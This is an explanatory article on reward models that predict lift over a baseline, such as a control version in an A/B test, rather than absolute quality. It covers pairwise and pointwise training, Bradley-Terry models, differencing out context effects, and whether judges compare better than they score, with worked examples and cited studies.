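# Reward models that predict lift over a baseline instead of absolute quality

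## What is a reward model that predicts lift?

A reward model is a learned function that scores the output of a generative model. It takes an output (text, an image, or a set of machine settings) and its context, and returns a number for how good the output is. Developers use that number to train the generator or to pick its best output. The scores can be based on human opinions, as in much chatbot training, or on records of behaviour such as clicks and purchases. Some reward models estimate how well an output will do on its own, for example that 2% of the people who see an ad will click on it. Others estimate how much better it will do than an alternative, most often the version a company already runs. Marketers call that difference lift, and a reward model that learns from such differences is a lift predictor.

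In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, the generator being trained is called the policy. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In a video game, the rules supply the score. Nobody has such rules for a good headline, so developers learn a scoring function from data and use it instead, as the RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, explains. In a simpler use, called best-of-N selection, developers leave the generator unchanged, sample N outputs and keep the one the reward model scores highest. In *Let AI Entertain You* (2023), ChatGPT wrote N email subject lines, a reward model chose one, and users received it. Best-of-N selection only requires the reward model to rank the candidates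 correctly. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the scores, because they determine how much each output changes the policy.

Lift predictors mostly learn from A/B tests, which are randomised experiments on live traffic. A site shows its existing version, the control, to a random part of its visitors and a new version, the variant, to the rest over the same days. Because visitors are assigned at random, any difference in outcome beyond sampling noise comes from the version. *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) describes a test on autodesk.com in which half the eligible traffic got recommendations from the old engine, which used fixed business rules, and half got them from a learned system. The control can also be a model that writes many texts, and the experimenter can randomise people other than the audience. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*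 (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Meta that randomised 34,849 advertisers to compare a new ad-writing model with an older one, the control.

Whatever stays the same while versions compete is the context: the product, the audience, the dates, the picture beside the text.

### Absolute score, lift and win probability

Two web pages each have a control and a variant, and the conversion rate is the share of visitors who buy. On page A, the control converts 1.0% of visitors and the variant 1.5%. On page B, the control converts 10% and the variant 11%. There are at least five ways to score each variant.

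| Measure | Calculation | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | the variant's own rate | 1.5% | 11% |
| Lift | variant minus control | +0.5 points | +1 point |
| Percentage lift | lift divided by control | +50% | +10% |
| Log ratio | natural log of variant divided by control | 0.405 | 0.095 |
| Win probability | chance that the variant records the higher rate, with 1,000 visitors per version | about 84% | about 77% |

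Which page has the better variant depends on the measure. Page B's variant has the higher lift, with ten extra sales per thousand visitors against five on page A. Page A's variant has the higher percentage lift, log ratio and win probability. Absolute scores are so much higher on page B that even its losing control, at 10%, scores far above page A's winning variant.

The log ratio gives much the same information as percentage lift but is easier to do arithmetic with. Going from 1.0% to 1.5% is a 50% rise and going back is a 33% fall, but the log ratios are +0.405 and −0.405. The log ratios of successive improvements also add up to the log ratio of the total improvement.

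Unlike the other measures, win probability depends on the size of the test as well as on the texts. (The figures above come from a normal approximation that counts a tie as half a win.) With 10,000 visitors per version, both variants win about 99% of the time or more, so win probability no longer distinguishes a modest improvement from a large one. In chatbot training there is usually no visitor traffic. A person or another model reads two answers and picks one, and an answer's win probability is the share of these comparisons it wins.

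Companies tend to publish percentage lift, as *From Sessions to Serving* does, and withhold the underlying rates. Converting a 50% lift into a number of customers requires the control's rate. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) gives the rates for two headlines that the news site Upworthy tested on the same article. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." drew clicks on 1.20% of showings, and a headline asking why no one calls Batman crazy drew clicks on 0.27%. The lift is 0.93 percentage points, which is a percentage lift of 344% and a log ratio of 1.49. The percentage lift is so large mainly because the losing headline's click rate is so low.

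### How developers build the comparison in

The comparison with a baseline can enter a reward model through its training labels, loss function, or input, or it can be applied only after the model has produced a score.

In the most literal design, developers compute the lift of each past candidate over its control and train a regression model to predict that number. Page A's variant gets the label +0.5 points, or +50%, and the target doesn't include the control's own level. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to a system that bids for advertising space. A conventional feedback controller adjusts the bids during the day, and each morning a neural network chooses the controller's settings for every campaign from nine options. The network's training targets are the day's budget use and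 cost per click, both expressed as lift over the production settings instead of in dollars. Zhou and colleagues say that this puts the two metrics on a comparable scale and gives the network a clearer learning signal. A language model can also predict lift from a prompt. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to predict the median gain of a proposed machine-learning experiment, given the reference experiment and any earlier results.

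This kind of regression doesn't require a control. One of the models that Jung and An trained predicts a headline's click rate, on a log-odds scale, minus the average for all headlines in the same test. That average is the baseline, so adding weaker headlines to the test changes a headline's label.

Pairwise training records which option won but not by how much. In the running example, both pages yield the same training row, "variant beat control", whether the lift was +50% or +10%. Jiang and colleagues used ads for which an advertiser had tried several texts while keeping the image, title and targeting constant, and labelled the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks per showing) as preferred. They also trained a pointwise model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, and it was worse at ordering similar texts. Ordinary chatbot reward models are also pairwise. *Expected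 Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) reports that the large majority of reward models in practical use learn the relative quality of two responses to the same prompt.

Some pairwise models read both candidates at once. Jung and An's pairwise classifier gets two headlines in one prompt and answers A or B. They combine its answers over both orders so that position does not matter. Such a model does not score a single headline, so Jung and An compute a score by averaging its answers against every other headline in the test.

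Another design compares every candidate with the same reference text. A human or machine judge decides which of the two is better, which puts the results for all candidates on a common scale. The reference can be whatever a company would otherwise have sent. *PushGen* (2025), on push notifications for videos, scores new and existing text with a reward model and counts how often the new text scores higher. That share was 44% for an untuned language model and 83% after fine-tuning. Both figures are based on the reward model's scores, not on judgments by the people who got the notifications.

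Finally, developers can train an ordinary reward model and do the subtraction afterwards. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled several responses to each prompt from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, scored them all, and used

reward = score of the new response − mean score of the baseline responses.

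Lai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MetaStrategy*, used a ratio instead. Their language model writes settings for the product ranking on the homepage of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and a separate evaluator scores the list of products that results. One part of the reward is

(score of the new list − score of the baseline list) / size of the baseline score,

with a cap on extreme values. They had a practical reason for a relative measure. The training system replays old requests through the current production software, whose models and data keep changing, so a score from one replay is not comparable with a score from another. Scoring both lists in the same call removes the problem.

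Subtracting and dividing can rank the same variants in opposite orders. With conversion rates as the scores, the subtraction gives page B's variant twice the reward of page A's (1 point against 0.5), while the ratio gives page A's variant five times the reward of page B's (0.5 against 0.1).

### The Bradley-Terry model and its missing zero

Most pairwise reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Each output y gets a score s(y), and the chance that one output beats another depends on the gap between their scores:

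P(v beats c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(v) − s(c)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ. It is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as the gap grows. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)),

averaged over all pairs, which pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently has the wrong way round. The size of a win plays no part. Meta's Llama 2 added a term that demanded a wider gap where annotators had stated a stronger preference, but the RLHF Book notes that Llama 3 dropped it because the benefit shrank at larger scale.

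*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists the formula's assumptions when people do the judging. Every response has a fixed true value for its prompt, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the model is Thurstone's (1927). In an A/B test, the noise comes mainly from which visitors happened to turn up and is close to normal, so the logistic curve is used there more for convenience than for accuracy.

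Once trained, the model takes a single output and returns a single number. Training determines only the gap between scores on the same page, so this number is not an absolute score, though it is easy to read as one. On page A, a gap of 1.68 between variant and control reproduces the win probability of 84%, whether the control and variant score 0 and 1.68 or 5 and 6.68. On page B, the gap has to be 1.19. If both controls score 0, page A's variant (1.68) outranks page B's (1.19). If 3 is added to both scores on page B, its variant rises to 4.19 and outranks page A's. The training loss is identical in the two cases because no training pair compares a text from one page with a text from the other.

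The RLHF Book makes this point for one constant added to every score. When all comparisons stay within a context, each context can have its own constant. In practice, one network scores every page, so each page does end up with some constant, but the comparisons don't determine which. Comparisons across contexts, which Sun and colleagues favour, would give all pages the same constant, though it would still be arbitrary. They prove that the estimated reward approaches the true one only up to an additive constant. They argue that this is enough because optimisation needs only the right order, which is true when choosing among ten texts for page A.

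An absolute score, by contrast, has a unit. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model called P[Love], which predicts how often users will give a chatbot's reply a "love" reaction. Its developers averaged the scores of ten successive chatbot versions over one fixed set of prompts and found that differences in these averages had a 0.95 correlation with changes in the reaction rate in live A/B tests. The comparison covered only ten versions, and using the same prompts made prediction easier because it kept the context constant. Even so, a model trained to give absolute scores can evidently forecast lift if one version's average is subtracted from another's.

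### Two meanings of "baseline"

In an experiment the baseline is the control, a real version that real visitors saw. In reinforcement learning the word has an older, more technical meaning: a number that the training algorithm subtracts from the reward before it updates the policy. In the simplest algorithms the update is proportional to

(reward − b) × the direction that makes the output more likely,

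where b is the baseline. Suppose the policy writes two texts for page A, and they convert 1.5% and 0.8%. With b at zero both rewards are positive and both texts get a push upwards, the better one a stronger push. With b at 1.0% the better text goes up and the worse one goes down. Averaged over many samples the two procedures move the policy in the same direction, because probabilities sum to one and a push for one text takes probability from the others. The second procedure gets there with less noise.

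The number b can therefore be almost anything that does not depend on the output being evaluated, such as a running average of past rewards, a second network's estimate, or the mean reward of other outputs for the same prompt. It need not correspond to anything a customer saw. The control's conversion rate qualifies because it is fixed for the page, and Shen and colleagues count lower variance among the benefits of their own subtraction. Dividing by the control's rate is different because it changes how much each page weighs in training. Lai and colleagues use both kinds of baseline. They include the evaluator's score for the production ranking in the reward, and the training step then subtracts the average reward of several attempts at the same request.

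## Why can a difference be easier to predict than a level?

Developers can train a reward model on the click rates from A/B tests or on the differences in click rate between versions in the same test. The differences are often easier to predict because wording accounts for only a small part of a click rate. The topic, the season and that day's visitors raise or lower the rates of all versions together, so subtracting one version's rate from another's removes their influence.

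The recorded click rate of version j in context i is the sum of three parts:

y_ij = c_i + t_ij + e_ij.

Here c_i is the context effect, t_ij is the effect of the text, and e_ij is measurement noise, the luck involved in showing a text to a limited number of people. For two versions in the same context,

y_i1 − y_i2 = (t_i1 − t_i2) + (e_i1 − e_i2).

The context effect is in both rates, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A model trained on the difference doesn't need to account for that effect, whether its source is recorded, such as the product, or unrecorded.

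### How much of the variation comes from the text

Suppose a company's ads have an average click rate of 3%. Context effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and text effects one of 0.2 points. If each version gets 2,000 showings, the noise has a standard deviation of √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000), or 0.38 points. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent effects add up, which gives:

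| Source of variation | Variance of one click rate | Variance of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 4.00 | 0 |
| Text | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Measurement noise | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Total | 4.19 | 0.37 |
| Share due to text | 1% | 22% |

Even a perfect model of the wording could explain only 1% of the variance of click rates. A regression model that minimises squared error on the rates can reduce its error far more by distinguishing popular topics from unpopular ones, and a small mistake about topics can add more error than everything it has learned about wording removes. If the model predicts differences instead, a perfect model of the wording would explain 22% of the variance, and the other 78% is noise that no model can predict.

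The noise figure in the example is realistic. *LOLA* (2024), which proposes an algorithm for running content experiments, reports that the average Upworthy test had 4.64 versions. Each version averaged 3,569 showings and 54 clicks, a click rate of 1.52%. With that click rate and number of showings, chance alone gives a version's measured click rate a standard deviation of 0.20 percentage points, about 13% of the rate, as in the example.

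Context has large effects on click rates in the same archive and text has small ones, although none of these studies splits the variance exactly as above. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 Upworthy headline trials in which click rates ran from 0% to 14.89%, with a mean of 1.39%. One more negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by a relative 2.3%, which would take an average headline from 1.39% to 1.42%. The age of the site when a story appeared, which is the same for every headline in a trial, had a coefficient about twenty times as large as that of the share of negative words (−0.309 against 0.015, each per standard deviation). Click rates can differ much more between whole headlines than one negative word would change them, as they did for the two Batman headlines in the previous section.

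Some context effects don't appear in any description of the ad. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger et al., 2021) reports that, according to former Upworthy staff, the audience could change from one test to the next. If an article about a celebrity was popular, that celebrity's fans made up most of the audience for any test running that day. A pointwise model can't learn this from the headline, but subtracting the baseline's result in the same test removes the effect.

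Subtraction works only if the versions shared a context. According to a reconstruction by Matias and colleagues, from June 2013 to January 2014 the site's cache served one version at a time when traffic was heavy, so versions in the same test could reach different visitors. Jung and An dropped the tests from that period.

The scale also matters. If a better headline raises clicks by a fifth, it adds 0.2 percentage points on a story with a 1% click rate and 1 point on a story with a 5% rate, so the difference in points still depends on the story's popularity. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the story's popularity cancels again. Robertson et al. and Jung and An both model clicks on a log-odds scale, with a separate term for each test.

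### What subtraction costs

A difference contains the noise of two measurements, so its noise variance is twice that of a single click rate. The variance due to text also doubles, so the ratio of text variance to noise variance in the example stays at about 0.27. The whole gain in predictability comes from removing context that the model could not otherwise have explained.

A pointwise model can usually explain some of the context variance, because developers give it the product, audience and date as inputs. If the model explains 90% of the context variance in the example, the text's share of the remaining variance rises from 1% to 7%. The share is 18% if the model explains 99%, and 22% if it explains all of it, the same as for differences.

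There is a simple condition for when differences vary less than levels. If two click rates have the same variance s² and a correlation of r, then

Var(Y₁ − Y₂) = 2s²(1 − r),

which is the equal-variance case of a formula in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*. This is smaller than s² only if r is greater than 1/2. In the example r is 0.96, because nearly all the variation is common to both versions. If the context effects had a standard deviation below 0.43 points instead of 2, r would be below 1/2 and the differences would vary more than the rates.

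Medical statisticians face the same choice when they have a patient's scores from before and after treatment. Senn, König and Posch (2026), in *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance*, compare three analyses: the final score alone, the change from the starting score, and a regression that takes the starting score as an input. If the two scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated treatment effect is proportional to 1, 2(1 − ρ) and 1 − ρ² respectively. With ρ at 0.5, subtracting the starting score gives the same variance as ignoring it, while the regression cuts the variance by a quarter. In large samples the regression is never less precise than either alternative, but in very small ones, estimating the extra coefficient slightly reduces its precision.

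A lift predictor can use the same idea by taking the control's click rate as an input and learning how much of it to subtract. Learning this makes little difference at a correlation of 0.96 (0.087 against 0.089), but it can help when the correlation is weak.

Developers can also subtract an estimate of the level when they have only one output per context. *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2017) introduced the R-learner, which subtracts an estimated baseline outcome and fits the treatment effect to what is left. For one family of regression methods, the paper proves that the error bound for the treatment effect is as good as if the baseline were known exactly, even when the baseline estimate improves much more slowly with more data. A rough estimate of a topic's popularity can therefore be enough to learn the effect of the wording.

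### Fitting rewards or reward differences

A September 2026 preprint by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Pointwise or Pairwise*, works out this trade-off for reward models. It covers data in which each context has several outputs and each output has a numerical reward. Value regression fits the model's score f(x, a), for output a in context x, directly to the observed reward r by minimising the average of

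(f(x, a) − r)².

Value difference regression takes two outputs a and a′ from the same context and minimises the average of

((f(x, a) − f(x, a′)) − (r − r′))².

Both methods use the same numbers, but the second keeps the size of each gap, which the Bradley-Terry loss discards. Lee and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to Bradley-Terry training.

Value difference regression doesn't require forming pairs. Subtracting each context's average error from the individual errors gives the same loss, up to a constant factor, and so does ordinary regression with a free constant for each context. Jung and An apply this idea to click counts. One of their models scores a single headline at a time, and training adds a term for the article's appeal, estimated separately for each test, so that the headline's score doesn't include the appeal of the story.

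The theory rests on one assumption about the expected reward:

r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x).

The model family must be able to represent f, but b can be anything. f may depend on the context, so a headline style can work for one kind of story and fail for another. The assumption fails if an effect differs between outputs in the same context and the model family cannot represent it, because subtraction doesn't remove such an effect. Lee and colleagues leave checking this assumption on language-model data to future work.

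Although b(x) is the same for all the outputs under comparison, it can bias a pointwise model when it is correlated with the wording. Suppose half of a site's stories are about celebrities and get a 5% click rate, the rest get 2%, and a question headline lowers either rate by 0.2 points. Writers use questions for 80% of the headlines on celebrity stories and 20% of the others. Question headlines then average 4.2% and other headlines 2.6%. A pointwise model that cannot recognise a celebrity story estimates that a question adds 1.6 points, when it actually subtracts 0.2. More data from the same site only makes this wrong estimate more precise. Random assignment of visitors doesn't help either, because writers still choose which headlines go with which stories.

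Lee and colleagues prove limits on how large the errors can get. Take n contexts with k outputs each and a finite family of candidate functions. Leaving out constant factors and a logarithmic term, the limits on the mean squared error, measured relative to each context's average, are:

- value regression: ε + (F² + FR)/n + σ²/(nk)
- value difference regression: F²/n + (σ² + FR)/(nk)

Here ε is the smallest mean squared error that any function in the family achieves on the true rewards, F is the largest score in the family, R is the largest reward and σ² is the noise variance. A context effect that the family cannot represent makes ε large, and more data does not reduce it. Value difference regression has no such term. The context effect can also increase R. The term containing R shrinks with the number of contexts under value regression but with the total number of outputs under value difference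 regression, so with four versions per test it is a quarter as large under value difference regression. Both limits include the F²/n term, because testing more versions of the same ad gives no information about new products.

These are upper limits, so a method with a lower limit doesn't necessarily do better on any given data. Lee and colleagues therefore also construct a case in which value regression keeps choosing the wrong output however many contexts it gets, while value difference regression almost always finds the right one. They say that they used AI tools to help write the proofs and that at least two authors checked each AI-generated proof.

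### Why neither method always wins

Differencing can be a disadvantage for linear models, which score an output by a weighted sum of its features. If the model can represent the rewards fully (ε = 0), the main error term for both methods is roughly the noise variance times the number of features, divided by the total number of outputs. The methods differ in a smaller term that depends on how unevenly the data cover the features, and this term can be far larger for either method than for the other.

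In a minimal example from Lee and colleagues, a feature equals 2 for a small share p of outputs and 1 for the rest, and the reward is the feature times an unknown weight. Every output's reward gives information about the weight, since even the common outputs have a reward equal to it. The difference between two rewards gives information only if the pair has one output of each kind. When p is 1%, the constant that measures how unevenly information is spread across samples is about 2 for value regression and 7 for value difference regression, and the error term depends on its square. In the reverse example, the rare feature belongs to the context, so differencing removes it and value regression has the larger constant.

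Choosing between value regression and value difference regression involves a bias-variance trade-off. Value regression is prone to bias, a systematic error, because it can count context effects as effects of the output. Value difference regression avoids that bias but throws away the information in the levels, so its estimates can vary more from one data set to another.

A simulation by Lee and colleagues varies two settings, δ and β, one for each side of the trade-off. Each data set had 200 contexts with eight outputs each. The reward depended on one yes-or-no property of the output, like whether a headline is a question, and the context determined which answer was better. In each context, the past data contained mostly one kind of output, and the other kind appeared with probability δ. β is the size of the context effect, on a scale where the output's own effect has size 1. The table gives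 the regret of value regression minus that of value difference regression, so negative numbers favour value regression. Regret is the reward lost by taking the model's top choice instead of the best output.

| Chance of the rarer kind (δ) | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 0.02 | −0.0040 | +0.0188 | +0.2485 |
| 0.20 | −0.0002 | +0.0090 | +0.1250 |
| 0.50 | −0.0001 | +0.0002 | +0.0045 |

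With no context effect, value regression had lower regret than value difference regression in all eight simulated problems at every δ above zero, but by at most 0.004. With a large context effect, value difference regression had lower regret by up to 0.25. In this simulation, unnecessary differencing therefore added far less regret than failing to difference when it was needed.

The top row is an exception because no context ever contained both kinds of output. Value difference regression therefore had nothing to compare, and it did much worse than the other method whatever the context effect. Variation in other properties doesn't make up for this. In a further run with δ at 0.02 and no context effect, Lee and colleagues changed which property the reward depended on. Both methods had a regret of 0.0003 when the reward depended on a property that varied freely within contexts. When it depended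 on the rarely varied property, only 8% of the signal was in the differences.

Developers who don't know which regime they are in can mix the two losses. Lee and colleagues chose the weights by cross-validation, checking how well each mixture predicted differences in held-out contexts. The chosen mixture performed close to the better method throughout the grid, except in the top row, where differences in the validation data cannot reveal the missing information either.

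### The test on language-model responses

Lee and colleagues tried both methods on real text. They collected 1,000 prompts from seven public data sets and generated 1,000 responses to each with a small Llama model. Three existing reward models supplied the rewards, one model at a time. The new scorers were linear, with 3,072 features from the Llama model's internal representation of each response. Value regression also had a single constant for all prompts. They trained the scorers on 800 prompts, with 2 to 512 labelled responses each. On the other 200 prompts, each scorer picked one of the 1,000 responses, and the regret was the gap in reward between its pick and the best response.

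With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, value difference regression had significantly lower regret under all three reward models. With 512 responses, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower. Lee and colleagues conclude that the better objective depends on how many labelled responses each prompt has.

They also tested a pairwise loss for guiding step-by-step search in competition mathematics. With a linear scorer, the pairwise loss led to 16 of 100 problems solved, compared with 15 for value regression. With a small neural network, the counts were 13 and 10. Each method had only one search run, so gaps of one and three problems are weak evidence.

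Results elsewhere are mixed, as they acknowledge in their review of earlier work. Pairwise training beat pointwise training in studies of mathematical reasoning and speech quality, but neither was consistently better in an early study of reward learning on Atari games. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) also used Atari games. It replaced the part of a reinforcement-learning system that estimates how good a situation is with one that estimates only differences between situations. The paper describes its performance as competitive with the standard method.

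### What this means for tests with two to five variants

Few companies test 64 versions of an ad, but that doesn't necessarily count against lift predictors, because the figure of 64 from the language-model result doesn't transfer directly. The number of prompts was fixed at 800, so more responses per prompt also meant more data overall, from 1,600 rewards to 409,600. At two responses per prompt, a scorer with 3,072 weights had only 800 differences to learn from. Data in A/B test archives is distributed differently. The Upworthy trials that Robertson and colleagues analysed contain 53,699 headlines, slightly more than the 51,200 responses at 64 per prompt, but spread over almost sixteen times as many contexts.

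There are two more reasons for caution. The scorers were linear, whereas most text reward models are neural networks, which can learn their own features and may recognise more of the context. The rewards also came from models that always return the same score for the same response, whereas click rates have measurement noise, which makes up 78% of the variance of a difference in the example at the start of this section.

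The cost of having few variants can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose a model estimates the effect of one text feature by least squares, and the feature varies as much within tests as between them. Cancelling the context uses up one measurement per test, so with k variants a share (k − 1)/k of the information is left. Differences then give the more precise estimate if

unexplained context variance > noise variance / (k − 1).

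With the noise of 0.38 points and context effects of 2 points from the example, this gives:

| Variants per test | Information left after differencing | Unexplained context effect above which differences win | Context variance a pointwise model must explain to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.38 points | 96% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.27 points | 98% |
| 5 | 80% | 0.19 points | 99% |
| 64 | 98% | 0.05 points | 99.9% |

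Predicting differences loses the most information when there are only two variants, because it discards half. Even then, a pointwise model would have to explain 96% of the context variance to do better, which would be hard if part of that variance depends on who visited the site that day. By the same calculation, levels would be the better target for a company that sends similar emails to the same list every week, since its context effects may be small and easy to predict.

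Variants in real tests often resemble each other, which makes differences less informative. If only a tenth of the feature's variance lies within tests, the threshold for two variants rises from 0.38 to 1.2 points.

Jung and An offer some evidence from real headline experiments with few variants. They used 7,537 experiments for training and 4,407 for testing, with an average of 4.28 headlines each. They fine-tuned the same language model in four ways, all of which remove the article's appeal in some form. Regression on centred click rates picked the better of two headlines 82.7% of the time, a pairwise classifier 85.5%, a model fitted to each headline's share of clicks within its experiment 86.5%, and a model with an explicit term for the article's appeal 87.4%. These figures cover only pairs with a statistically clear winner, which 67% of the test experiments had, so accuracy on a typical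 pair is lower. The model with the appeal term found the top headline in 47% of all the test experiments.

Thousands of small tests were therefore enough to train a useful predictor. The comparison suggests that cancelling the context matters more than pairing headlines, since the model with the appeal term reads one headline at a time. It doesn't show that predicting differences works better than predicting levels, because all four methods cancel the context. Jung and An don't claim that the model with the appeal term is better than the one fitted to click shares, because their planned comparison could not rule out a gain of zero.

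The choice of variants in a test may matter more than their number. In the simulation by Lee and colleagues, the rarer kind of output had a 2% chance of appearing, and with eight outputs per context, about 15% of contexts contained both kinds. With two outputs, only 4% would. According to Matias and colleagues, Upworthy's writers had no notion of a control group and tested the versions they expected to do best, which can keep whole styles from ever being tested against each other. If a retailer tests emails with a discount only against each other, and emails without one only against each other, the effect of the discount is part of the context and cancels out with the rest of it.

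## Do human and AI judges compare better than they score?

A company without enough traffic for an A/B test can ask people, or a language model, to judge the candidates instead. The judges can score each text, say from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two. Scores depend partly on the judge, much as click rates depend partly on context. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgements from experts in both formats. The experts' mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. When such different judges score different texts, a poor text can get a higher score from a generous judge than a good text gets from a severe one.

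In the simplest model, a score is the sum of the text's quality, the judge's personal offset and noise. Subtracting two scores from the same judge removes the offset, so ratings can provide this benefit of comparisons too. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) does this with scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses. It pairs hypotheses only within a set of five that the same scientist rated, and trains a reward model on the pairs.

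Subtracting one separately assigned score from another doesn't remove drift in the judge's standards. If a judge becomes stricter during the afternoon, the texts at the end of the pile get lower scores than they would have got in the morning. A judge who sees two texts side by side is equally strict with both.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone put this into a formula. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, assumed that a judge's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of σ₁ for the first item and σ₂ for the second. If S₁ and S₂ are the items' typical values, then

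S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here x₁₂ is the share of judgements that favour the first item, converted to standard deviations of a normal curve, and r is the correlation between the two impressions. A generous mood raises both impressions, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because an unusually good item makes the one beside it look worse.

With equal standard deviations, the expression under the root is 2σ²(1 − r), the same as for the difference between two click rates. If one text is better by σ, judges pick it 72% of the time when r is −0.5, 76% when r is 0 and 92% when r is 0.75. Thurstone thought r was close to zero for complex material such as handwriting, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that comparing two ads is more reliable than scoring them.

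### Experiments with both formats

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. To compare the formats fairly, they turned each worker's numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, counting a tie as half an error. If a worker's numbers are all too high or too low by the same amount, that offset cancels in both formats, so it can't explain any remaining advantage of comparing.

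A follow-up by the same group, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), has revised figures:

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
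| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answer, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing was faster than scoring in all seven tasks and had a lower error rate in six. The exception was taglines, the task closest to writing ads. In the 2014 figures, comparing had the lower error rate for taglines too, but only slightly, at 29% against 31%. Both papers suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting.

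A lower error rate doesn't settle the choice of format, because a score can carry more information than a choice between two items. Shah and colleagues therefore asked which format gives the better estimate of quality from n judgements of d items. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the noise in a score and σ_o that of the noise in a comparison. For the best estimator in the worst case, the mean squared error per item is:

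- scoring: dσ_c²/n
- comparing: between 0.0008κ × dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o²/n

κ depends on how far apart the items can be relative to the noise, and is never above 1/4. Since n and d enter both lines in the same way, collecting more judgements doesn't change which format is better. The noise decides it, but the constants are too loose to give a usable threshold. Even with κ at 1/4, the formulas guarantee an advantage for comparing only when σ_o is less than a ninth of σ_c, and for scoring only when σ_o is more than 70 times σ_c.

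The threshold can be made sharper for two texts of nearly equal quality if the noise is normal. One choice between them then carries as much information as a direct measurement of the quality gap with a variance of (π/2)σ_o². Two scores with independent errors measure the gap with a variance of 2σ_c², so one comparison is more informative than two scores if σ_o is below 1.13σ_c. If the errors in a comparison were also independent, σ_o would be 1.41σ_c and scoring would be better. Comparing is better only if Thurstone's r, the correlation between those errors, is above about 0.36. When one judge gives both scores, subtracting them already removes the shared error, so comparing is better only if seeing the texts together makes the judgement itself more precise.

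Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values in three tasks, using answers from five randomly chosen workers per format. For city distances, the squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar noise, the errors were almost equal (0.358 from comparisons and 0.350 from scores). Comparisons gave the more accurate ranking in all three tasks. They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one. This isn't possible for taglines, which have no known answers.

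### Ratings and preferences as training data

The best-matched test found little difference between reward models trained on scores and those trained on comparisons, although more reliable labels should make for a better model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each of two responses on five-point scales, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Cleaning left 6,766 pairs for training. The researchers trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each involve picking the better of two responses.

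| Labels and training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0% |
| Preferences, Bradley-Terry, winner only | 91.5% |
| Preferences, Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Preferences, model reads both responses and names the winner | 90.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded, including how strongly they preferred the winner. But the preferences were not wholly independent of the ratings, because annotators had just rated both responses when they stated a preference. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. Comparisons still picked up finer distinctions. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. In early attempts, Bradley-Terry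 models trained on preferences converted from ratings were also weaker than those trained on preferences that annotators had stated directly.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts agreed somewhat more when they compared than when they scored. Individual experts' rankings had correlations of 0.777 to 0.923 with the group's ranking when they compared, and of 0.714 to 0.870 when they scored. These figures measure only agreement, so they can't show that the comparisons led to a better reward model.

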